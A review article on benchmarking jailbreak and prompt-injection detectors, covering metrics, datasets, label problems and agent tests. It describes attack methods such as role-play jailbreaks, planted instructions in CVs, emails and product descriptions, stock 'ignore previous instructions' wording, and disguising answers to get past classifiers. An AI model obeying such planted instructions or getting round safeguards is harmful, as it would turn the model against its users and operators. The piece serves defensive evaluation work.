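# How prompt-injection and universal jailbreak detection are benchmarked

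## What is a jailbreak detector, and what does "universal" mean?

A jailbreak detector is a program that labels text entering or leaving a large language model as an attack or as benign. Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to refuse certain requests, like those for help with weapons or cyberattacks. Companies also build language models into products that read email, browse the web and run code. Some people find wordings that get around the refusals, and others plant instructions in the material these products read. Refusal training stops only some of these attacks, so Google and Meta, among others, run detectors alongside the model. The refusal training and the detectors together make up the model's safeguard.

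Researchers and companies regularly describe new detectors as state of the art, and a few as universal. The value of these claims depends first on what a detector should catch, and researchers have not agreed on that.

### Jailbreaks, injections and plain harmful requests

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. If a user asks a chatbot for a cruel poem about a colleague, the request is harmful but contains no trick, and a well-trained model refuses it. If the user then asks for the same poem inside a story whose narrator never refuses anything, and the model writes it, the second request is a jailbreak.

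A prompt injection hijacks the model's task, and the output need not be harmful. The injection is direct when the user types it, as when someone tells a translation tool to write code instead. It is indirect when it sits in content that the model reads on someone's behalf. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) mentions a hiring program that an attacker can steer into answering "Hire him" whatever the CV contains.

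Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, distinguish jailbreaks from injections by what each attack works against. A jailbreak works against the model's own safety training, while an injection overrides the instructions of an application or a user because the model fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. The two categories overlap, but some attacks belong to only one. An injection can make a support bot recommend a competitor without involving any harmful content, and a role-play trick sent to a model outside any application is a jailbreak with no instructions to override. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) likewise treats injection as confusion between information and instructions, not merely as a problem of harmful text.

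A detector that has learned to spot dangerous topics therefore finds little to flag in the doctored CV. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested five jailbreak detectors on 203 injections, and each detector missed between 51% and 91% of them. A detector can also catch one kind of jailbreak and miss another. In the same study, Meta's original Prompt Guard, a small text classifier, flagged all 1,000 jailbreak prompts sampled from an internet collection. It flagged none of 315 harmful requests in Bengali, presumably because they contained none of the trick wording it had learned to find.

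Loose naming makes this worse. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI security, complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Prompt Guard had separate labels for the two, but *PromptShield* (2025) found that it classed "hello!" as an injection. After Prompt Guard's developers said that its "jailbreak" label was closer to the usual definition of prompt injection, *PromptShield* used that label to score it as an injection detector. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) reserves "prompt injection" for instructions in third-party content, which leaves out the user of the translation tool.

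Researchers also disagree over whether a jailbreak must contain a harmful request. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) separates the jailbreak technique from the request it carries, and points out that detectors which judge replies also flag harmful replies that no jailbreak produced. In *JavelinGuard*, Datta and Rajasekar (2025) describe a prompt from a public test set that is worded like an attack but contains no harmful request. It is a long, fussy prompt about translating a historical novel, and it ends by telling the model to override all previous requests. The test set labels it a jailbreak, while Datta and Rajasekar call it benign, so a detector that flags it is scored as right or wrong depending on whose label is used.

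### How detectors work

Fine-tuned text classifiers are language models, usually small, that developers train further on labelled examples to output a score for each label. Many detectors based on large language models have 7 to 22 billion parameters, while Stepanov and Smechov built classifiers with fewer than 100 million. Their multi-task versions score toxicity and jailbreaking separately, so a text can be toxic without counting as a jailbreak.

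A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that is given a written instruction instead of special training. The instruction in *PromptShield* defines prompt injection and requires an answer of 1 or 0. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes AlignmentCheck, which is part of Meta's open-source toolkit for protecting AI agents. In AlignmentCheck, the judge receives the user's original request and the agent's latest action, and checks whether the action serves the request.

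Probes work on activations, the internal numbers that a model computes for every token (a word or piece of a word). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, which multiplies each token's activations by a set of learned weights, averages the results over the whole prompt, and flags the prompt if the average is high enough. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. The Google DeepMind team also combined a probe with a prompted judge. The probe classifies prompts with very high or very low scores, and the judge is used only for the uncertain cases in between. This combination made fewer errors than the judge alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

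Other methods alter an input and compare the model's responses. JailGuard makes several slightly changed copies of an input, sends them all to the model and measures how much the replies differ. Zhang and colleagues reason that small changes tend to break an attack, whereas an ordinary question gets much the same answer however it is worded. The method requires several model calls for every input.

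Exchange classifiers judge a reply together with the prompt that led to it. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, previously used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could get past this pair by having the model disguise its answer, which then looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the prompt. The replacement system checks the prompt first, then rechecks the exchange as the model writes its reply. A benchmark that consists only of prompts cannot test those later checks.

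### What the numbers measure

Most detectors output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. The hypothetical detector below gives one of four scores to each of 100 attacks and 100 benign prompts.

| Score | Attacks | Benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 70 |

With the threshold at 0.6, the detector flags 80 attacks and 10 benign prompts. Its true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of attacks that it flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign prompts that it flags, here 10%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, here 80 out of 90, or 89%. Precision depends on the mix of inputs as well as on the detector, and it drops sharply when attacks are rare. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR: 2 × 0.89 × 0.80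 / (0.89 + 0.80), or about 0.84.

Changing a detector's threshold changes its TPR and FPR. At 0.8, the TPR falls to 60% and the FPR to 2%. At 0.3, they rise to 95% and 30%. Each threshold, together with its TPR and FPR, is called an operating point. F1 is a poor guide to choosing one. It is slightly higher at a threshold of 0.3 (0.844) than at 0.6 (0.842), even though the lower threshold triples the false alarms.

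AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on choosing a single threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt, with ties counted as half. Of the 10,000 such pairs in the table, the attack scores higher in 8,730 and ties in 930, so the AUROC is about 0.92. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use in a product, a buyer cannot tell from it how many attacks the detector will catch at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

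### Why a missed attack may still fail

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that get the attacker what they wanted. It describes the whole protected system, whereas the figures above describe only the detector. At the 0.6 threshold, 20 of the 100 attacks reach the model. If the model refuses 15 of them, the ASR is 5%. If a more compliant model refuses only 4, the ASR is 16%, even though the detector and its TPR of 80% are unchanged. For a detector that screens prompts, the ASR equals the share of attacks it misses multiplied by the share of those missed attacks that the model complies with.

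Wang and colleagues measured both quantities on the same 1,000 internet jailbreaks. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o, acting as a judge, gave the reply the top harmfulness score. They placed Llama Guard, a language model that Meta fine-tuned as a safety classifier, in front of two older open models, and it let 56.3% of the prompts through.

| Guarded model | ASR without Llama Guard | ASR with Llama Guard |
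|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 7.8% | 6.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 47.4% | 19.4% |

Llama Guard blocked about 437 of the 1,000 prompts with either model. This prevented about 280 successful attacks on Vicuna but only about 16 on Llama 3, which would have refused nearly all of the blocked prompts anyway. Someone who saw only the 6.2% ASR for Llama 3 might credit the detector with protection that came almost entirely from the model. A cruder filter in the same study, which flags text that a language model rates as improbable, blocked none of the prompts, yet the ASR with Llama 3 was still only 7.8%.

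Rates of missed attacks can also mislead when the detectors being compared check different text. When Wang and colleagues ran Llama Guard on Llama 3's replies instead of on the prompts, the share of attacks that passed the detector fell from 56.3% to 6.1%, but the ASR barely changed, from 6.2% to 6.1%. If the model has already refused an attack, its reply contains nothing harmful for the detector to miss.

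TPR is useful for choosing a detector to put in front of any model, and ASR for judging whether a particular product is safe to release. Neither measure can replace the other, so a result that includes only one is incomplete.

### Two meanings of "universal"

"Universal jailbreak detection" can refer to one detector that works across many kinds of attack, across different models, or across text and images. It can also mean protection against universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get a model to comply with most requests in a dangerous domain. The two meanings are easy to confuse, and they need quite different tests.

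JailGuard claims universal detection. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 11,000 items covering 15 types of jailbreak and injection, in text and images, and report 86% accuracy on text and 83% on images. They argue that earlier detectors suit only particular attacks. But they tuned JailGuard's settings on the same 15 attack methods, recommend retuning for each model, and concede that it may fail on unseen attacks. They report over 80% accuracy on benign inputs, so the false positive rate could be nearly 20%.

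Breadth across models is also hard to achieve. GradSafe, which detects jailbreaks from the guarded model's internal gradients, missed 60% of the 1,000 internet jailbreaks when Wang and colleagues used it with Llama 3, and more than 99% with Vicuna. Llama Guard, which reads only the text, missed 56.3% in both cases.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), also from Anthropic, provides the usual starting definition of a universal jailbreak. It is a prompting approach, possibly automated, that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a specific domain and draws out highly detailed, specific harmful information. The three conditions come from a worry about a non-expert who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon. The method must be reliable because such a person cannot check the answers. It must work across most queries because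 the project has many steps and the person needs help with nearly all of them. The answers must be detailed because general knowledge is not enough to carry out a laboratory procedure.

The condition about detail can exclude even attacks that evade detection, because disguising requests and replies can make the model much less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4. Its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other.

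Studies differ on how many queries a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. Sharma and colleagues say the "vast majority", which Cunningham and colleagues restate as "a majority". *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares the safeguards of leading models, counts a jailbreak as universal when its ASR exceeds 75% in at least one of the misuse domains tested. A strategy that works on six questions out of ten meets the "majority" definition but not the leaderboard's, so counts of universal jailbreaks from different studies are not directly comparable.

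A detector can have a high TPR and still miss a universal jailbreak. Suppose a test set applies 100 attack strategies to the same ten questions, which makes 1,000 prompts, and two detectors each catch 990 of them. The first misses ten prompts from ten different strategies, while the second misses all ten prompts from a single strategy. Both have a TPR of 99%, but if the model complies in full with whatever gets through, only the second system has a universal jailbreak. Conversely, a safeguard can withstand every universal jailbreak in chemistry and still let through individual harmful answers, or do nothing to stop prompt injections. In Anthropic's first large red-teaming exercise, in which the company paid outsiders to try to break its safeguard, participants extracted some harmful information without finding a universal jailbreak.

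Some announcements use "universal" in a way that fits neither meaning well. Chennabasappa and colleagues call PromptGuard 2 a "universal jailbreak detector", where "universal" seems to describe the attacker's wording, such as stock orders to ignore all previous instructions that someone could paste into almost any application. The Meta team deliberately made the detector narrower than its predecessor, Prompt Guard, which was also meant to catch general hijacking of a model's goals and raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted. They leave subtler hijacking to AlignmentCheck. Their in-house jailbreak test measures whether PromptGuard 2 detects jailbreak techniques, whatever the content, so it cannot show whether any one strategy would get a model to help across most of a dangerous domain.

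## Which datasets and benchmarks are used to test detectors?

Researchers usually test a detector on a public collection of labelled prompts and count how many it classifies correctly. They often reuse the same collections, so a fault in one can affect many published scores. *CourtGuard* (2025), which proposes an injection detector made of several language-model agents, reports results on LLMail-Inject, NotInject and Qualifire. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, took attacks from PINT and BIPIA. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, built a new benchmark partly from Qualifire, deepset and Dolly.

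Damianakis and Psounis surveyed more than 20 public injection datasets released between January 2022 and May 2026 and found that none uses a standard set of attack categories. Some datasets only mark each prompt as an attack or benign, while others describe the attacker's technique in free text. The researchers merged twenty of the datasets and, after removing exact duplicates, had 444,498 distinct attack instructions. The requirements for scoring well vary a great deal from one dataset to the next.

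### The collections that recur

Most of the attack shares below come from *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), which catalogued 18 collections while comparing classifiers. Fomin capped the larger sets at about 10,000 prompts (15,000 for BIPIA), so the table gives the size of the whole collection where a fuller count exists. Some of those counts come from HiddenLayer, a security company that has reviewed the public injection datasets.

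| Collection | Size | Source | Share labelled as attacks | What a positive label means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | Academic researchers | 100% | A plainly harmful request |
| HarmBench | 400 | Academic researchers | 100% | A harmful request, sometimes with supporting text |
| WildJailbreak | 2,210 (test portion) | Allen Institute for AI | 90.5% | A harmful request wrapped in a trick such as role play |
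| deepset | 662 | The company deepset | 37% | An attempt to override instructions, often to get politically slanted text |
| Qualifire | 5,000 | The company Qualifire | 40% | A "jailbreak", which here includes injections |
| SafeGuard | 10,296 | Public repository | About 30% | An injection that manipulates the model's context |
| Mosscap | About 280,000 | Players of a password game by the company Lakera | 100% in Fomin's count | An attempt to extract a password |
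| Gandalf (summarisation) | 114 | Lakera | 100% | An indirect attempt to extract a password |
| BIPIA | 15,000 (sample) | Microsoft | 95% | An instruction planted in an email, code or a table |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | Academic researchers | 100% | An instruction planted in a tool's reply |
| LLMail-Inject | 208,095 distinct prompts | Entrants in a Microsoft contest | 100% in Fomin's count | An email submitted to the contest |
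| Dolly | About 15,000 | The company Databricks | 0% | None: the prompts are ordinary instructions |
| NotInject | 339 | Li and Liu | 0% | None: the prompts are harmless but contain words common in attacks |

Several other datasets recur. JailbreakBench contains harmful requests and benign ones in a similar style. WildGuardTest mixes harmful and harmless prompts, some worded as jailbreaks, and its positive label means harmful content. PINT, a mixture of attacks and benign text, comes from Lakera, which also sells the detector Lakera Guard. WildChat contains real conversations with ChatGPT, and ToxicChat contains messages that people sent to a public chatbot. Both contain some harmful content, so researchers who want benign examples have to filter them first. OR-Bench and XSTest consist largely of safe requests that sound unsafe, because they were designed to test whether chatbots refuse too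 readily. Some teams release their own test set alongside a detector, as with GenTel-Bench and PromptShield.

A large dataset can have little variety. Mosscap players were all trying to get a password, so the dataset's 280,000 rows cover one goal in many wordings. By contrast, the 400 requests in HarmBench cover several categories of harm.

Many of the collections also contain only attacks or only benign prompts. After merging Gandalf into Mosscap, Fomin had 17 datasets, of which six contained only attacks and five only benign prompts. AdvBench alone can show how many harmful requests a detector flags, but a program that flags everything would score 100% on it. To measure false alarms, a researcher has to add benign prompts from another source, and the result then depends on that choice as much as on the attacks. Combining datasets this way also lets a detector score well by recognising which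 dataset a prompt came from.

### What a positive label means

AdvBench is the clearest example of a dataset whose prompts are inconsistently labeled. They are plain harmful requests, with no disguise or role play, but papers on jailbreak detection often use them as jailbreaks.

In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) define a jailbreak as a prompting strategy that attempts to circumvent a model's safety mechanisms, but they take their positive examples from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which are collections of harmful requests. They did not check whether any model complied. Their method separates harmful requests from benign ones, as they say at one point. This is useful, but it is weak evidence that the method would detect a prompting strategy designed to get around safety mechanisms.

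Fomin's results for two off-the-shelf injection detectors, one from Protect AI and one from deepset, show how much the choice of positives matters. Both detectors are fine-tuned versions of the same small language model and ran at their default settings.

| Text tested | Flagged by Protect AI's detector | Flagged by deepset's detector |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (AdvBench, HarmBench) | 0.0% | 99.8% |
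| Jailbreaks | 73.6% | 96.6% |
| Indirect injections | 8.0% | Over 99.9% |
| Password extraction | 100% | 100% |
| Benign prompts | 4.2% | 82.4% |

Protect AI's detector flagged none of the harmful requests, which is not obviously a failure, because those requests contain no injected instructions to detect. It flagged 8% of the indirect injections, which is a failure, because the product is meant to detect them. A single "attack detection" score over all four rows would combine these two results. The deepset detector would score very well, but only because it flags nearly everything, including four out of five benign prompts. Llama Guard shows the opposite pattern to Protect AI's detector, flagging 97.4% of the harmful requests and 27.4% of the indirect injections.

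Qualifire has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its positive label is "jailbreak", but HiddenLayer found that the prompts with this label include both prompt injections and role-play jailbreaks. *CourtGuard* describes the dataset as a mix of benign and jailbreak prompts, and uses it to test a prompt-injection detector. If that detector doesn't flag a role-play prompt that hijacks no application, the test counts a miss, although the result may be correct under the detector's definition of injection.

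Contest submissions used as positive examples may not all be attacks. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a challenge in which entrants wrote emails meant to hijack an assistant that would read them. The organisers released all 461,640 submissions, of which 208,095 are distinct, and warn that it is hard to determine which ones contained injections. For a more reliable subset, they selected 25,323 from the first phase that at least triggered a tool call, whether or not the whole attack worked. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that only about 2% of the distinct entries in this contest and a similar one achieved their objective.

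*CourtGuard* takes a random sample of 5,000 contest submissions and treats all of them as attacks. A failed submission can still be an attack, since a detector should flag an injection even if the contest's defences blocked it. But contestants also submit half-finished attempts and tests of the system. When the detector doesn't flag a submission, the score doesn't show whether it missed a dangerous email or correctly ignored a harmless one. The organisers recorded which objectives each submission achieved, so researchers could report the detection rate for successful submissions separately, which would be more informative than the overall rate.

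HiddenLayer describes Mosscap as an unlabelled mixture of malicious and benign text, while Fomin counts every row as an attack and puts each one after a system prompt that tells the model to protect a password. The system prompt makes the attack label more defensible, because a casual question about a password can be an attempt to extract it when the model has been told to keep it secret. It does not justify labelling a player's greeting as an attack. A detector that reads only the player's message has a different and harder task with the same labels.

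### Old templates and noisy labels

Even correctly labeled examples can be too easy. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) argues that the attacks in deepset and two other popular collections, Jailbreak Classification and ChatGPT Jailbreak Prompts, repeat a few old templates that many detectors have already learned from. The benign examples are often greetings or simple factual questions. A detector that looks for words such as "ignore" and "override" can do well on a test like this, then miss a newly worded attack and block a legitimate instruction that contains one of the words. The paper also criticizes contest data because entrants aim to solve a puzzle, often by making the model print a set phrase, rather than to steal data or deceive anyone.

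A three-person team at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, built a private test set of 929 prompts. The 770 benign prompts came from public-service chatbots and include complicated instructions that resemble attacks. The 159 attacks came from an automated method in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt to get past another. Protect AI's detector caught 39.6% of these attacks. Shire and Kim also ran it at its default threshold on the main test split of PIDS-Bench, where it caught 85.8% of attacks.

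The size of that gap is hard to interpret. Many of the Singapore attacks are disguised requests for harmful information, which Protect AI's detector was not built to find, and nobody outside the agency can inspect the set. Le and colleagues also used the set to show the merits of their own prompted judge, whose instructions explicitly permit the kind of workflow orders that the benign half includes to trigger false positives. Still, their basic criticism does not depend on these numbers, because anyone can open the public sets and see the repeated templates.

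HiddenLayer reaches similar conclusions, with a more obvious interest in them. The company sells detectors, and its review ends by recommending independent security firms such as HiddenLayer. It presents its ratings as professional opinion and gives no count of mislabelled rows. But the complaints are specific enough for others to check:

- Qualifire comes out well, with apparently little label noise.
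- In deepset, many of the "injections" are attempts to provoke politically biased speech. HiddenLayer says that examples of this kind often contain no attack technique. It suggests using the set mainly to test political guardrails.
- One collection of 535,000 prompts, merged from several others, labels half of them as benign, but HiddenLayer did not find those consistently acceptable.
- HackAPrompt, a set of 602,000 contest entries, has no labels, and a large part of it tries to get the model to print one boastful phrase.

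To support its opinions, HiddenLayer also sent prompts from four of the datasets to three language models, with about 250 prompts in each group on average, and measured how often the models refused. They refused HackAPrompt entries much less often than the attacks in Qualifire and in a multilingual set called Yanismiraoui. HiddenLayer takes this as a sign that HackAPrompt entries are not very threatening, but admits that the most dangerous attacks also get few refusals, because the model complies. A low refusal rate could therefore mean that the attacks are weak or that they are very effective, and the only way to tell is to read the replies. HiddenLayer bases its view that these attacks were weak on a few sample replies from GPT-4o.

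New benchmarks can inherit problems from the datasets they reuse. Shire and Kim took 676 injections from Qualifire and 126 from deepset and kept the original labels. They describe both sources as coming from real deployments, which is very different from HiddenLayer's account of deepset. They were more careful with their deliberately difficult benign prompts. One of them checked a sample of 200 and confirmed 197 as benign. A second person, who could not see those labels, agreed on whether the prompt was benign in 199 cases. Few datasets in this field include such a check, and it makes false alarms on those prompts much harder to dismiss as labelling mistakes.

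### How hard negatives change a score

Many tests contain hardly any hard negatives, which are benign inputs that look like attacks. *PIShield* (2025), for instance, measures false positives on text from standard language tasks such as grammar correction, spam detection and summarisation, and on passages that accompany yes-or-no questions. A low false-positive rate on this text is useful evidence for someone screening news articles, but weak evidence for a help desk where customers write "please ignore my previous message".

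Li and Liu created NotInject to measure this weakness, which they call over-defence. They ranked words by frequency in a set of attacks and in a set of benign prompts, and looked for words that ranked much higher among the attacks. GPT-4o-mini and then three people with security expertise removed words that had no real connection to attacks. GPT-4o-mini then used the remaining trigger words to write 113 harmless sentences with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. Li and Liu used the model again to check for accidental injections, and reviewed all the sentences by hand.

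Li and Liu then compared detectors on these 339 sentences and on attacks from PINT and BIPIA. The detectors included GPT-4o, prompted to act as a judge, and their own InjecGuard.

| Detector | Attacks caught | NotInject sentences correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 97.1% | 0.9% |
| Protect AI | 48.6% | 56.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 53.2% | 87.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 28.3% | 99.7% |
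| GPT-4o | 79.1% | 86.7% |
| InjecGuard | 77.4% | 87.3% |

The attack and NotInject columns need to be read together. Prompt Guard scores very well on attacks, but it passed only three of the 339 harmless sentences, so it had probably learned mostly the vocabulary of attacks. The NotInject column is no better on its own, as Llama Guard 3's results show, because every sentence in NotInject is benign and a detector that never raised an alarm would score 100%. For the same reason, Li and Liu's description of 50% as random guessing is misleading. A program that flagged one input in twenty at random would pass 95% of NotInject and catch 5% of attacks.

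Li and Liu acknowledge that NotInject's few hundred sentences, written by a language model, may not capture the variety of real requests, especially in specialised fields such as medicine and finance. The set could therefore understate how often detectors wrongly flag harmless requests.

Nikolenko and colleagues give a more extreme example. Their method measures how uncertain a model is about each next token as it reads a prompt, and uses the trend in that uncertainty as the score. They paired the three sets of harmful requests with two benign sets, the chatbot conversations in UltraChat and the benign part of WildJailbreak. The best-performing score on Llama 3.1 8B had an average AUROC of 0.941. When they used the benign prompts from JailbreakBench instead, the average fell to 0.348.

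| Model | AUROC with UltraChat and WildJailbreak benign prompts | AUROC with JailbreakBench benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

The method did worse than guessing on all three models. With Llama, a randomly chosen benign prompt got a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmful one about 65% of the time. The harmful requests came from the same three sets throughout. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that their signal reflects how a prompt is put together rather than whether it is harmful. They argue that this need not mean more false alarms in practice, since most users send routine requests. That may be true of many products, but the 0.941 score shows only how well the method separates particular harmful and benign datasets, not how well it recognises harm.

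Their results also show that whether a benign prompt is a hard negative depends on the detector, so researchers cannot assume a benign set is difficult because of its source. The benign prompts in WildJailbreak, for example, were easier for this method than the ordinary conversations in UltraChat.

Unlike the previous two experiments, Shire and Kim's tested how a properly trained conventional detector handles difficult benign text from real people. Their best detector, a fine-tuned text classifier, reached an F1 of 0.988 on held-out prompts from the same sources as its training data, and flagged only 1.2% of the benign ones. But it flagged 31% of 872 benign prompts chosen from public collections of instructions and conversations because they mention subjects such as security, system prompts or model behaviour. It flagged 48% of another 600 benign prompts that Shire and Kim commissioned or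 wrote to resemble injections.

Raising the threshold did not solve the problem. In one training run, 32% of the hard negatives scored 0.9 or more, so even a threshold of 0.9 would have wrongly flagged them. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for three types of detector and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging no more than 10% of the 872 prompts. The lowest average flagging rate they could get was about 23%.

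A simple keyword filter caught just 3.5% of the injections in the main test and raised no false alarms there, yet it flagged 23% of the hard negatives. This suggests that the cause is shared vocabulary, since people who write about security use the same words as attackers, or at least as the attackers in the test sets. Shire and Kim caution that these rates come from a stress test and do not predict a product's false-alarm rate. A programming forum would probably see far more messages like the hard negatives than a cooking website would.

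A prompted judge's false-positive rate also depends on the benign set. Fomin told Llama 3.1 8B to act as a security analyst and label a mixture of benign text and indirect injections. The model caught 93% of the injections and flagged 18.9% of the benign text overall, but it flagged 40.6% of prompts from OpenOrca, a set of ordinary instructions, and 91.1% of the benign emails in BIPIA. Using only one of these benign sources would have produced a very different false-positive rate for the same judge.

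### When training and test data share a source

A detector can also score well because the test resembles its training data too closely. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) used the Jailbreak Classification dataset to train a classifier on a model's internal activations. They used the classifier's output to decide which layers of a model to skip when it received a suspicious prompt. They tested this method on 100 jailbreaks and 100 benign prompts from another collection, In the Wild Jailbreak Prompts. It stopped 78 of the jailbreaks and left the replies to 94 of the benign prompts intact.

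But the jailbreaks in Jailbreak Classification came from In the Wild Jailbreak Prompts. Kadali and Papalexakis give this connection as a reason for their choice, because it keeps the two sets consistent. They call the test set distinct from the training data but report no check for prompts that appear in both. Some of the 100 test jailbreaks may therefore have been in the training data, word for word or with small changes.

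Removing duplicate prompts would solve only part of this problem. People who share jailbreaks online borrow from each other, and both datasets consist mainly of personas, role play and orders to drop all rules. Kadali and Papalexakis point out that neither dataset contains attacks produced by automated optimisation. Even if no prompt appears twice, the result of 78 out of 100 applies to a familiar type of jailbreak.

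Fomin's audit suggests that verbatim copying of attacks between datasets is not widespread. Across the 18 collections, 10.5% of prompts exactly matched a prompt in another collection, but all of these were benign, such as common instructions and email headers. The audit did not cover the two datasets that Kadali and Papalexakis used, and exact matching would miss a copied attack with a few words changed.

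A detector's training and test data can share an origin without sharing prompts, and this may be true of InjecGuard. To reduce false alarms, Li and Liu tested an early version of the detector on each token in its vocabulary separately and noted which ones it flagged. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 benign sentences using random combinations of one, two or three of these tokens, and added the sentences to the training data. The share of NotInject sentences that the detector let through rose from 64.3% to 87.3%.

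Li and Liu present this as an improvement that required no over-defence dataset, and no NotInject sentences were used in training. But GPT-4o-mini wrote both the training sentences and the NotInject sentences, from the same kind of instruction and with the same numbers of suspicious words. The detector may have learned to recognise harmless uses of "ignore" in general, or only in sentences GPT-4o-mini generates this way. Its accuracy on ordinary benign text from other sources also rose, from 81.4% to 85.7%, so some of what it learned does carry over. That gain is much smaller than the 23 points on NotInject, although there was also less room for improvement.

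Shire and Kim also added hard negatives to the training data, in the style of the 600 purpose-written prompts. This nearly eliminated false alarms on those 600 prompts. On the 872 prompts from public collections, the false-alarm rate stayed far above 10%, and adding more examples of the same kind did not help. Testing only on the purpose-written prompts could therefore have suggested that the problem was solved.

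They took two precautions that other benchmark builders could copy. They kept each prompt and all its paraphrases on the same side of the split between training and test data, so that a detector could not train on one version and be tested on another. They also reported results separately for prompts made from templates and prompts from real sources. Their best detector had an F1 of 0.997 on the template-based prompts and 0.983 on the rest, so including template-based prompts in a test set slightly raises the overall score.

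### Labelled prompts and agent tests

All the tests so far measure whether a detector labels a piece of text correctly. Other benchmarks run a whole agent and evaluate its actions. The best known for prompt injection is AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which an agent uses tools to carry out a user's tasks while some of the data it reads contains planted instructions. AgentDojo measures whether the agent carried out the attacker's instruction and whether it still did what the user asked.

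The two approaches can rank detectors differently. For example, an agent might have to summarise 100 inboxes, each containing one malicious email. Detector A flags every inbox, and the system then refuses to continue. Detector B finds 90 of the malicious emails and deletes only those, and the agent obeys the attacker in three of the remaining ten inboxes.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
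| Attacks flagged | 100 | 90 |
| Agent hijacked | 0 | 3 |
| Summaries delivered without a hijacking | 0 | 97 |

A does better on labelled attacks and is hijacked less often, but nobody would use it because it never delivers a summary. An agent test exposes this failure because it counts completed tasks, which a set of labelled attacks cannot do. Labelled benign prompts would also expose it if A flagged inboxes with no attack in them. If A flagged only the inboxes that had been tampered with, no test of labels would reveal the problem, because it lies in what the system does after the alarm.

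Shire and Kim argue for testing detectors separately, because the success rate of attacks on an agent partly reflects the model's own resistance. They also object that benchmarks such as AgentDojo, BIPIA and InjecAgent do not treat false alarms on benign input as a main result.

Some injections, however, are only recognisable in context. In one InjecAgent example, an agent looks up a product in an online shop, and the product description contains a polite request to email the user's search history to someone. The request would be an ordinary instruction if the user had typed it, but it is an attack because it arrived in a product description. A detector that receives only the text of the request cannot distinguish the two cases. Fomin could not run Prompt Guard 2 or Llama Guard on this dataset in the intended form, because neither accepts descriptions of the agent's tools.

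A dataset's name does not always show which kind of test a paper ran. InjecAgent was built to test whether agents obey planted instructions, but Fomin used it to test classifiers. Fomin wrote the agent's tool call in advance, inserted the malicious reply, and checked only whether a classifier flagged the result. One classifier flagged 98.9% of the examples, but this figure does not measure whether the agent would have obeyed the planted instructions. Comparisons of whole models, such as those from MLCommons and FORTRESS, score what a model produces rather than how a detector labels its input.

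Agent tests show the consequences of an attack more realistically than a list of prompts does, but their attacks can be just as narrow. Damianakis and Psounis sorted attacks by how the injected text works on the model, for example by imitating a system message or giving the model a false reason to comply. They found that common benchmarks left some of these methods untested. Entrants in LLMail-Inject, who could change their emails after seeing what failed, favoured methods that are underrepresented in the benchmarks. An agent can therefore withstand every attack in such a benchmark without being tested much against the methods people choose when they are trying to succeed.

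## What do state-of-the-art results compare against?

A claim that a detector is state of the art depends on which other detectors its developers compared it with and how those detectors were run. Six claims made between 2023 and 2026 show how much these comparisons vary.

JailGuard, from Zhang and colleagues, compares the replies a model gives to altered copies of an input. *GenTel-Safe* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a small text classifier, GenTel-Shield, and its own benchmark, GenTel-Bench. SusFactor is another small classifier, from 0DIN, a company that runs a bug bounty programme for jailbreaks. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) describes a detector that reads a model's activations and checks whether the most similar stored examples are attacks. NeuralTrust sells detectors and has published test results for four of them. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) evaluate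 a detector made by their own company, Constellation Network.

| Detector and date | Claim | Test data and who built it | Compared with | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard, first posted December 2023 | 86.14% accuracy on text, 82.90% on images | 11,000 items covering 15 known attack types, assembled by JailGuard's authors | 12 defences, run by JailGuard's authors | Tuned on 70% of the test data |
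| GenTel-Shield, September 2024 | F1 of 97.7% on jailbreaks | GenTel-Bench (84,812 attacks plus benign prompts), built by GenTel-Shield's authors | Seven detectors | Not stated |
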